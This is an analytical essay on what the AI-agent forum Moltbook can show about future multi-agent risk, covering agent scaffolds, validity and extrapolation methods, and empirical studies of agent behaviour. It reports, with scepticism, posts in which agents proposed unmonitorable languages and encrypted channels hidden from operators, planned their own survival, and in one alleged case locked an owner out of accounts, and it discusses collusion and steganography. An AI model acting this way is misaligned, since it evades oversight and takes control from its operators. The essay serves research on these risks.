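# What early hobbyist communities of AI agents can and cannot tell us about future multi-agent risk

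## What are hobbyist agent communities, and which risks are they said to foreshadow?

A hobbyist agent community is a shared online space where AI agents read and reply to each other's posts, and where private individuals set up most of the agents, usually for fun or out of curiosity. The best known is Moltbook, a forum that opened on 28 January 2026 and officially lets only AI agents write. Within days, some observers saw it as a first look at what happens when large numbers of AI systems interact without close supervision. Others called it theatre. The disagreement matters because technology companies plan to connect far more agents than Moltbook has had, and Moltbook is one of the few places where outsiders can watch many agents interact.

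### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools and memory so that it can act over many steps, such as searching the web, editing a file and then emailing the result. The software that connects them is called the scaffold, and it also supplies the model's schedule and standing instructions. The operator is the person who sets up the agent, writes its instructions and can prompt it at any time.

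Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free and open-source scaffold that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. OpenClaw runs on the operator's machine, sends requests to a model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and receives tasks through a messaging app such as Signal or Telegram. With the right permissions, it can manage a calendar, make purchases and act in the operator's online accounts.

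Much of what distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another is in a folder of plain text files. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the default versions. The personality file, SOUL.md, begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." and encourages the agent to have opinions. A second file, AGENTS.md, contains working rules. The model starts every session with no memory of the last one, so under these rules it first reads the personality file, a file about the operator and the notes from today and yesterday, and it writes down whatever it will need later. A separate long-term memory file is used only in private conversations with the operator, to keep personal details out of group chats. Operators can also install skills, which are folders of instructions for particular jobs, often written by strangers.

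The heartbeat lets an agent act without a fresh request. It is a timer in the scaffold that wakes the agent at regular intervals, typically about every half hour, to decide whether to act. The agent reads a short checklist and either works through it or replies that nothing needs attention. An operator can put a visit to a forum on that checklist, so a post that appears while nobody is at the keyboard may follow from a line the operator wrote weeks earlier. Under the default rules, an agent should ask before posting publicly, so one that posts freely on Moltbook is presumably following an instruction that goes beyond the defaults.

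Wilson and colleagues also measured how much the files matter. They ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week, waking each one about every twenty minutes. Four of them differed from a control agent only in the personality file. Posts and comments averaged 9 words for the agent told to speak rarely, 261 for the agent told to explain everything fully, and 92 for the control. Four more agents kept the default personality but ran on other models, and averaged between 96 and 216 words. Each condition had only one agent, so the smaller differences deserve little weight, but noise is unlikely to explain the gap between 9 and 261 words, which is in the direction of the instructions.

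### Moltbook from January to December 2026

Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, launched Moltbook and said that an AI assistant had written all of its code. The site looks like the discussion forum Reddit, with threads, votes and topic groups called submolts. To join, an agent registers through the site's programming interface, and its operator vouches for it with a public message on the social network X. The agent can then post, comment, vote and follow other agents by sending commands to the site, while humans are only allowed to read.

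That last rule was weak from the start because nothing on the site checked that a poster was a machine. In February Moltbook added a test meant to screen out humans, in which the agent must solve a small arithmetic problem in garbled text within five minutes before its post becomes visible. A person can get round this by giving the problem to a language model. How much of the content came from agents acting on their own is disputed.

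In Moltbook's first week, MOLT, a cryptocurrency token launched alongside the site, rose by more than 1,800% in a day. On 31 January the site went offline for repairs after journalists reported that an unprotected database let anyone take over any agent. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called Moltbook "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen, and soon afterwards called it "a dumpster fire". The programmer Simon Willison thought the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data, but he also saw them as evidence that agents had become much more powerful within a few months. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that daily posts climbed into the tens of thousands and then levelled off, while the number of agents posting for the first time spiked early and then fell.

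Ownership changed quickly too. Steinberger announced in February that he would join OpenAI and that a foundation would look after OpenClaw. On 10 March, Meta bought Moltbook for an undisclosed sum and brought the forum's team into its AI division. Moltbook was still running at the end of November.

The site's size depends on what one counts. On 6 June 2026 it listed 2,895,874 registered agents but only 206,839 human-verified ones, about one in fourteen. People could easily register many agents. In February the security firm Wiz found that 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. That is close to the verified count, so "millions of agents" overstates the active population at least tenfold.

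Moltbook had predecessors. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues placed 25 characters, each driven by a language model, in a simulated town, where they spread rumours and formed relationships. Project Sid (2024) raised the number to about 1,000. Both were closed simulations. Chirper.ai, a social network for AI accounts, was open to the public and ran for months with some 65,000 agents. Enthusiasts have also put several models into one channel on Discord, a chat service, and let them talk to each other, with people free to join in. Li and colleagues single out Moltbook for its scale and for the memory that each agent carries from session to session. Scale distinguishes it more clearly, since memory was already central to the design of *Generative Agents*. Moltbook was new in combining an open forum with agents that strangers had configured independently, many of which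 also had access to their operators' files and accounts.

### The risks that observers saw in it

*AI Safety Newsletter #68*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, took an alarmed view. It called the early results "a harbinger" and listed posts that had troubled people. Several agents proposed a language that humans could not monitor. One argued for encrypted channels closed even to the operators, and another posted an encrypted message that suggested pooling resources. An agent that had reflected on its dependence on humans listed what it would need to survive without them, starting with money. In the most dramatic story, an agent with the goal of saving the environment spammed other agents with advice, then locked its owner out of all accounts until the owner shut it down. The newsletter presents the lockout as an allegation and warns that pranks and human prompting are hard to tell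 apart from an agent's own output.

These worries are examples of multi-agent risk, meaning harm that arises from the interaction of several AI agents and that testing each one alone may not reveal. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further, claiming that safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a test of one agent can reveal, for instance, that it obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's message, a weakness that would help a failure spread.

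*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed survey of the field, predates Moltbook by almost a year. It sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one copy to pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, the American convention, and the other to pull to the left, a convention they attribute to India. A vision model described road scenes to both copies, and each chose its manoeuvre. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The result shows that two drivers who are each competent by local standards can fail as a pair, but it doesn't show how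 often this would happen on real roads, because the researchers deliberately gave the copies conflicting conventions.

In this scheme, conflict is any outcome, not only fighting, in which agents with different but partly compatible goals miss an alternative that would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. The standard case is the depletion of a shared resource. If several agents each manage a fishing boat on the same lake for a different owner, each does better by catching a little more, but together they empty the lake.

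Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. Hammond and colleagues give the example of the German retail petrol market, where rival stations' pricing algorithms, which were not language models, ended up colluding at drivers' expense. They also put steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text, under collusion.

They expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable, because in those cases the agents' goals conflict with the outcome that people want. Observing a forum of clumsy agents might therefore lead us to overestimate the future risk of miscoordination from stronger agents and underestimate the risk of conflict and collusion.

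Alongside the failures, Hammond and colleagues name seven risk factors, which can combine and overlap.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads agents to deceive one another or to miss a deal that would help both |
| Network effects | A small change in a few agents, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group |
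| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour agents with undesirable traits |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops, as in a market crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or bind themselves to threats |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Many connected agents open new routes for attack, and one breach leads to others |

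Some of the posts that alarmed the Center for AI Safety fit this scheme better than others. The private languages and encrypted channels bear on collusion, and the offer to pool resources has something to do with emergent agency. The survival list and the lockout fit badly, because Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. An agent could plan for its own survival, or seize its owner's accounts, without any other agent involved. Some of what made Moltbook frightening was at most evidence about individual agents in an unusual setting.

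Specialists were worried about multi-agent risk before Moltbook existed. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own over several rounds. The experts judged 24 kinds of risk over five years, each rating severity only for the kinds they knew, and 109 of them claimed expertise in multi-agent risks. Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe, a group led by dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. But the experts gave all 24 risks, including multi-agent risks, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe (for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses) by 2030, assuming governments and companies take practical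 countermeasures.

Those percentages are better read as a measure of concern than as a forecast. Saeri and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers, and that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The written comments partly explain the middling rank. One expert saw multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate danger. Another feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents while depending on them too heavily to switch them off.

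### From the forum to the future

Anyone who says that Moltbook foreshadows such dangers is drawing a conclusion about one population from another. The source system is the community that people observed, which had fewer than 200,000 active agents, most of them on the same scaffold, writing forum posts. The target system is the future population of agents that the conclusion is about. One candidate comes from Meta, which owns Moltbook. *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reported in October that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants "billions of Muses in a network at scale" (Muse is Meta's personal agent), working together on behalf of people and businesses. How the agents would work together is still unclear.

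The two systems differ in size and purpose, and probably in ability. A common measure of ability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. A person could read a page of posts and add a comment in a few minutes. Running part of a business for a week is a different kind of work, and it gives agents more opportunities to help, obstruct or exploit one another.

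Different observations of the source system support different claims about the target system. A single authentic post proposing a secret code shows that an agent can produce such a proposal, but not that other agents would adopt the code or use it against their operators. A careful count of such posts would give their frequency on Moltbook in 2026, but using that count to make a prediction about Meta's network would require further assumptions.

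## What has to hold before a finding about weak agents applies to strong ones?

A finding has to be sound in its original setting before it can apply elsewhere. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, write a general causal claim as "α causes β in γ", where α is the cause, β is the effect, and γ is the conditions in which α produces β. Such a claim can be wrong in four ways: the real cause may be something other than α, the real effect may be something other than β, the two may occur together without α causing β, or α may cause β in some conditions but not in γ.

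Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the proposed cause produced the result. The usual threat to it is a confound, another factor that could produce the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is meant to measure, so it concerns the labels α and β. External validity is the degree to which a finding from one setting holds in another. Writers on AI don't use these terms uniformly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, count a mismatch between a test score and the ability behind it as a failure of internal validity, but under the definitions here it is a failure of construct validity.

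### The three validities on Moltbook

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to separate what agents on Moltbook did by themselves from what their operators made them do. Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site every four hours or more, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and that human prompting would make the intervals irregular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average, counting a result below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Li also traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them, found irregular timing in four, and concluded that humans had driven most of the material that alarmed people.

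Posting times can be irregular without human influence, so using them to measure it raises a question of construct validity. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts a random half of the time scores about 0.7 with no human involved. It would count as autonomous only if it posted more than three-quarters of the times it woke. An outage can push the score above 1.0, which random skipping can't do. Twenty intervals of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours, the length of Moltbook's shutdown in early February, give a score of about 1.4 unless the analyst removes the gap. One observation does support Li's measure. After the shutdown, operators had to reconnect their agents by hand, and the agents with irregular timing came back first, as one would expect if their operators were paying closer attention.

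Whether prompting produced the viral posts is a question of internal validity, and the evidence that it did is thin. More than half of the classified agents had irregular timing, and six drawn at random would include four or more irregular ones about 44% of the time. The tracing therefore barely distinguishes the originators of viral posts from the other agents.

Even if the method worked perfectly, its findings might not apply to other agents. The method depends on the heartbeat, the regular schedule on which Moltbook's agents wake, and a company's agent that wakes whenever a customer writes has no such schedule. The percentages also describe only two weeks on one site. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, which seems right for Moltbook too.

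Formal safety tests have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of agents' behaviour and decides whether each is safe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on the test's main measure. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

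### Four kinds of claim

How valid a finding needs to be depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. People who cite agent communities make at least four kinds of claim, and each applies to stronger agents under different conditions.

The most modest claim, that a behaviour can occur, needs only one authentic case, however odd the setting. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended laboratory experiments on these grounds in 1983, arguing that artificial findings are interesting because they show what can occur, even if it rarely does. Kirgis and colleagues likewise note that a few confirmed incidents may be enough for some safety analyses, such as searching an agent's logs for deleted databases. Extending the claim to stronger agents requires reason to believe that they keep the ability and that nothing in their training or scaffold stops them from using it. Even then, the claim is only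 about ability. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) separates capability, whether a system can do something, from propensity, whether it tends to. For example, an agent that can invent a secret code when told to may never do so unasked.

It is harder than it looks to tell whether an agent's behaviour was its own or prompted by a person. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and observers took this as evidence of language. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Moltbook's operators could also prompt their agents, often deliberately, and readers who saw a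 screenshot had no recording they could check for prompting.

A claim about how often a behaviour occurs needs a count of the occasions on which it could have occurred, and a baseline for how often something similar would happen by chance. Washoe's observers had neither. Applying the rate to other agents also requires knowing which agents produced it. Wang and colleagues first tested seven models and saw a trade-off: models that were better at recognising harmless records as harmless tended to carry out more harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64, but with 18 models it was +0.02. When they drew sets of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

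Claims about mechanism, meaning what produces a behaviour, are the most useful for forecasting, but observation alone rarely settles them. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle that any set of observations fits several rules with different predictions about the next case. Suppose that agents on a forum copy whatever they have just read. The rules "agents copy what they read" and "agents copy what they read until they are able to judge it" fit every weak agent equally well but make opposite predictions about strong ones. More posts from weak agents would not help to choose between them. To see whether the same mechanism still operates in stronger agents, researchers have to vary both the agents' ability and the suspected cause.

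A finding that weak agents don't do something is the hardest kind to apply to strong ones. If nobody finds a behaviour in 10,000 posts drawn at random, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a network with a billion posts a day would see it 300,000 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addressed this gap between testing and deployment. It estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad response, measured how the highest of those probabilities grew with the number of queries, and used that growth to forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume tested. This method extends a result to more queries, but not to a different model. The absence of a behaviour also means little unless the observed agents were capable of it and had some occasion to show it.

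### Adjusting for a different mix of agents

For claims about frequency, there is a formula. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of a given age in the same way in both cities, one can take the result for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

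$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Applied to agents, the symbols mean the following:

- $y$ is the outcome, here that an agent obeys a harmful instruction.
- $x$ is the treatment, here that an agent receives the instruction. Writing $do(x)$ means that a researcher sends it, instead of looking for agents that happened to receive it, which may differ from the rest.
- $z$ is the characteristic on which the two populations differ, here whether an agent is weak or strong.
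- $P$ is a probability in the source system, $P^*$ is a probability in the target system, and the vertical bar means "given".
- $\sum_z$ is an instruction to add up the results for every value of $z$.

$P(y \mid do(x), z)$ is the rate at which one kind of agent obeys in the source, $P^*(z)$ is that kind's share of the target, and the left-hand side is the expected overall rate in the target.

Suppose, for illustration, that weak agents obey a harmful instruction 10% of the time and strong agents 2%. In a community that is 80% weak, the overall rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. In one that is 10% weak, it is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. The rate falls by two-thirds without any agent becoming safer. The number of harmful acts may still rise if the population grows. If each agent receives one harmful instruction, 200,000 agents at the 8.4% rate commit 16,800 harmful acts, while a billion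 at the 2.8% rate commit 28 million.

The calculation is correct only if each kind of agent behaves the same way in both populations, and Pearl and Bareinboim show that this condition can easily fail. Suppose the researchers in Los Angeles had recorded language skill instead of age, but age was what affected people's responses. New Yorkers with a given level of skill might be older or younger than Angelenos with the same skill, and would then respond differently. "Weak" could likewise stand in for another trait. If the weak agents on a forum obey because they run on cheap models with little safety training, the 10% figure will not hold for weak agents whose developers trained them carefully.

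The formula also gives the wrong answer if the treatment changes $z$. Using strength as $z$ avoids this problem, since receiving a message doesn't make an agent stronger. But the problem would arise if an analyst sorted agents by how many of their neighbours were repeating the instruction, because the instruction itself changes that number.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, states the limitation more generally. Populations can differ in how common a characteristic is, how strongly it affects the outcome, and whether the causal pathway exists. Reweighting corrects only for the first difference. One of Khosrowi's examples is extra tuition, which might help pupils in one school system but harm them in another where classmates stigmatise those who receive it. Adjusting for the number of pupils with tutors would not turn the positive effect into a negative one.

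### When the target contains a new kind of agent

Now suppose the target is 10% weak agents, 40% strong agents and 50% agents of a new kind that can work unattended for weeks. The weak and strong agents contribute 1.0 and 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate. No agent of the new kind ever joined the source community, so the source data give no value of $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ for that kind, and collecting more data there would not change this. The new kind could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points, so the overall rate lies somewhere between 1.8% and 51.8%.

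Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, or positivity. *Anchors Away* (2026), on comparing medical treatments from separate trials, defines it formally as the requirement that any combination of characteristics with a positive probability in the target population also has a positive probability in the source population. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) adds that a characteristic cannot be used for adjustment if it completely separates the two populations. Its example is hospital type, when applying results from teaching hospitals to community clinics. Strength would be such a characteristic if every future agent were stronger than every agent on Moltbook.

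*Transportability without positivity* (2023) criticizes two common ways of handling a target that is partly unlike anything in the source. An analyst can restrict the conclusion to the part of the target that resembles the source, but that no longer answers the original question. Or the analyst can leave the characteristic that differs out of the calculation, which is safe only if that characteristic hardly affects the outcome. Here, that would mean assuming that strength makes little difference, which is the point in dispute. The paper proposes filling the gap with a simulation. For agents, the simulation would have to rest on a theory of how stronger ones behave.

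Even when the overlap is perfect, multi-agent risk poses a further difficulty because agents can influence one another. *Anchors Away* lists a second standard assumption, no interference, which means that one individual's outcome does not depend on the treatment others receive. This assumption can fail on a forum, where agents read one another's posts. A strong agent that obeys a harmful instruction 2% of the time when alone might obey far more often after seeing fifty others do so, or it might take their behavior as a warning. Researchers could treat the whole community as the unit of study and let $z$ describe communities instead of agents, but then all of Moltbook would count as a single observation.

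### The extrapolator's circle

Each of these conditions requires knowledge of the target, yet people turn to a source system because they can't study the target directly. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). We must already know a good deal about how the target works to tell whether a model resembles it in the ways that matter, and if we knew enough, we might not need the model. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott explains that assuming similarity until someone finds a relevant difference doesn't help, because that rule lets us extrapolate more freely the less we know about the two systems.

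Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the chain of steps from cause to effect in the model, then compares it with the target only at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by some moulds, which cause liver cancer in rats but did not do so in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed them to people to see which animal humans resemble, so they compared how the body processes the poison in each species. The first phase is similar in all three. In the second, mice neutralise the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not, so rats are the better model. The most informative comparison is at a late step through which the whole effect must pass, because a difference that blocked the process earlier would show up there.

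For a harmful instruction to spread through a forum, an agent has to read it, act on it and repeat it where other agents will see it. Researchers could test whether strong agents repeat such instructions without building a forum full of strong agents. If strong agents never did, the instruction could not spread among them by that route. But a strong agent with access to email and shared files can pass on messages in ways a forum agent can't, so the instruction might still spread without being repeated on the forum.

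Khosrowi identifies a deeper limit in predictive extrapolation, where the cause has not yet operated in the target and process tracing has much less to work with. The aflatoxin case was what Khosrowi calls attributive extrapolation. People had already eaten the poison and some had developed liver cancer, and the question was whether the poison had caused the cancer, since many of them also had hepatitis B. Handing out free bed nets in a new region calls for prediction instead. The nets reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds, but in some places people have used them for fishing. Before the nets are handed out, nobody can tell from that region's figures which will happen. A network of a billion agents that nobody has switched on presents the same problem.

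Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking residents what they would do with a net. Testing parts of the process suits agents well because developers can test a new model alone or in small groups before connecting it to millions of others. Asking models what they would do is less promising because their answers may not match their behavior.

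Reynolds argues that two well-supported inferences do not automatically form a well-supported chain, because the second may start from something other than what the first established. For example, one study might show that weak agents repeat harmful instructions, and another that strong agents obey instructions from a colleague. Even if both were right, they would not show that strong agents pass harmful instructions on to each other. Reynolds gives a real case from legal research, where vendors advertised AI tools as free of invented answers because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found invented answers in more than 17% of queries.

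### How far should an observation move a belief?

Most observations of agent communities meet these conditions only in part, but they can still count as evidence. A likelihood ratio can express how strong that evidence is. It is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds.

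Suppose that, before looking at any community, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that large groups of future agents will coordinate against their operators' wishes. That is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Observation | Chance of seeing it if the hazard is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming posts | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
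| Sustained, unprompted coordination with effects outside the forum | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% |
| No such coordination among agents able to achieve it | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 15% |
| No such coordination among agents too weak to achieve it | 99% | 99.5% | 0.995 | 19.9% |

Alarming posts raise the odds that the hazard is real only from 0.25 to about 0.30, because a forum of language models trained on science fiction, with operators who enjoy provoking them, would probably produce such posts anyway. Unprompted coordination that lasted and had effects outside the forum would raise the odds from 0.25 to 2.5. Such coordination is less likely than alarming posts even if the hazard is real, but it would be very surprising if the hazard were not real.

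Counting the same evidence repeatedly can make weak evidence look strong. Twenty alarming posts, each treated as an independent observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would raise the belief from 20% to about 89%. If the twenty agents run on the same model, or copied one another, the posts may provide little more evidence than a single post. Reynolds makes the same point about studies that share data or test related models.

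The last row of the table is relevant to anyone reassured by the clumsiness of early agents. Agents that lose track of a plan after a few messages will fail to organise whether or not stronger agents could succeed, so their failure moves the belief by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A failure by agents that could coordinate, and had some reason to, would lower it to 15%.

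## What did agents on Moltbook do, and how much of it was their own doing?

Researchers have published more than a dozen studies of Moltbook since February 2026. They largely agree that the site had an enormous number of posts, comments that arrived within seconds, and very little conversation. They disagree about how much of this the agents did on their own. That question is more important for forecasting, because a post that an operator dictated is poor evidence of what agents do when nobody is directing them.

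### A busy forum with little conversation

The longest record comes from De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, whose revised paper covers 27 January to 6 October 2026. They found that the roughly 185,000 active agents, taken together, behaved like people on Reddit and Twitter in several respects. The number of comments per post has a heavy tail, with most posts getting few or none and a tiny minority getting thousands. On the curve they fitted to posts with at least 100 comments, about one in 17 of those posts would have 1,000 or more, compared with between one in eight and one in five on the curves that earlier researchers fitted to Reddit. A slightly different type of curve fits the Moltbook data better, but the general shape is similar.

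Attention to Moltbook posts also fades in nearly the same way researchers had found on Twitter. A post gains comments at a rate roughly inversely proportional to its age, so a ten-hour-old post attracts them at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. On Reddit, upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments, but a Moltbook post with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. This difference remained after checks for downvotes, the age of the post and the author's standing, and its cause is unknown.

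De Marzo, Marin and Garcia excluded from these results 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with spam comments. Those posts were only 0.8% of the total but had about ten million comments, roughly half of those collected. The number of active agents peaked at nearly 124,000 a week during the launch, then quickly fell by more than 90%.

Studies of who answers whom found much less resemblance to human forums. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined nine days of activity by 27,269 agents. Only 4.1% of contacts between agents were reciprocal, meaning that if agent A commented on something by agent B, B also commented on something by A. About 89% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and no exchange went more than four replies deep. The median wait for a first comment was 16 seconds.

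Zhang and colleagues also counted words associated with social institutions and concluded that agents had developed governance, economies and organised religion within days. They found nearly 100,000 mentions of governance, but agents can mention governance without having any. The best-known religion, Crustafarianism, with a lobster god and a theology of moulting, had 153 posts and 51 subscribers.

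*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how little the agents interacted. In 91.4% of the threads that drew comments, the post's author never commented. The researchers used a classifier that labels whether one message supports, contradicts or rephrases another. It detected none of these relations between comment and post in 64.6% of cases, and detected contradiction in 0.01%. The chess community discussed many topics but not chess. A single default community held 63% of all posts, and the researchers identify 64% of those as automated commands for minting cryptocurrency tokens, which would be about 40% of everything posted in the period.

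Li and colleagues asked whether taking part in Moltbook changes agents, as joining a community often changes people. They found that individual agents' writing drifted only modestly, that feedback did not steer it, and that no agent or post became a lasting reference point for the rest. The feedback result is contested, since *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that agents shift their content towards whatever gets upvoted.

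The table includes the timing study by Ning Li, who also measured reciprocity.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Result on interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | 137,485 | 345,580 | 4.1% reciprocity |
| Ning Li | 27 January to 10 February | 226,938 | 447,043 | 1.1% reciprocity |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 1.3 million | 6.7 million | 3.3% reciprocity |
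| De Marzo, Marin and Garcia | 27 January to 6 October | 4.2 million | 19.6 million | Larger discussions grow wider but not deeper |

Some of the thinness is due to how researchers measured it. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 85.6% of threads are flat, with no reply to any comment, but the median thread has only two commenters, and a thread with a single comment is always flat. Among discussions with at least 25 comments, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found only 13.2% to be flat, although half of these larger discussions went no more than three levels deep. Moltbook's interface also made it hard to collect nested comments, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) treats its own reciprocity figure as a lower bound for a similar reason. The comparison with people is also rough, because the 22% reciprocity that Zerhoudi and colleagues quote for Twitter is the share of users who follow each other back,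 which takes less effort than replying. Accounting for these problems would probably narrow the gap between agents and people but not close it.

### How copying can produce human-looking totals

Activity on a forum can have a heavy tail, as it does on human forums, even when there is almost no conversation. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) show this in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, using a very simple model of agents leaving notes on a public wiki. Each time a simulated agent writes somewhere new, it either starts a page, which happens 26% of the time, or picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on the same page. A page with 20 of those 100 edits has a 20% chance of being picked this way, and being picked gives it another edit. Popular pages therefore tend to attract more edits, although the simulated agents have no interest in any topic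 and don't know how popular a page is. In the model, 2.8% of pages attract at least 20 different agents, compared with 3.1% in the real record.

Moltbook's agents also mostly found one another through a feed. Ning Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents took place on new posts with fewer than ten upvotes. The model by De Marzo and colleagues shows that a heavy tail is weak evidence of social life, since agents that only respond to whatever is in front of them would produce one too. They built it for the wiki, so it doesn't establish what happened on Moltbook. Even if Moltbook's agents were only copying, their likeness to people may be real, because similar copying models reproduce the rise and fall of baby names. Copying also matters for multi-agent risk, because whoever writes first can steer later agents that follow what they see.

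### How much the forum's own instructions explain

Agents on Moltbook followed instructions from the site. An agent that installs the Moltbook skill adds an instruction to its heartbeat checklist to download a file from the site's server at regular intervals and follow it. The site's staff could change the behaviour of thousands of agents overnight by editing that file.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and measured activity before and after six changes. On 8 February, new rules limited agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March, a rewritten checklist included an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. The earlier checklist had no step for agents to read replies to their own posts, which may be why they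 so rarely returned to those posts.

The researchers conclude that agents carry out explicit steps and ignore general advice, but their evidence is mixed. Agents' top priority on the March checklist was to respond to activity on their own posts, yet over the next four days the share of threads in which the post's author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The checklist also included an instruction for agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Four days may have been too short for agents to adjust.

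The before-and-after comparisons also lack a control group. After Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion from its main community on 14 February, the number of such posts there fell by 83%, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts became much rarer too. The instruction files clearly affected how much agents posted, but their effect on what agents said is harder to see. One exception is that the files suggested agents share something they had helped "your human" with, and before the shutdown 17.2% of posts contained phrases such as "my human".

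### Can posting times reveal who was in control?

Ning Li's timing score is the most ambitious attempt to determine whether agents or humans were in control. The score is the coefficient of variation of the intervals between an agent's posts (their standard deviation divided by their average). Li treats a low score, which means regular posting, as a sign of autonomy and a high score as a sign of human prompting.

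An agent that posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has an average interval of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.71 hours. Its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average, is about 0.18. Li would class this agent as autonomous because the coefficient is below 0.5. Intervals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 15 hours have almost the same average, 3.95 hours, but a standard deviation of about 6.4 hours. Their coefficient is about 1.6, and Li treats anything above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Li treats values between 0.5 and 1.0 as unclear.

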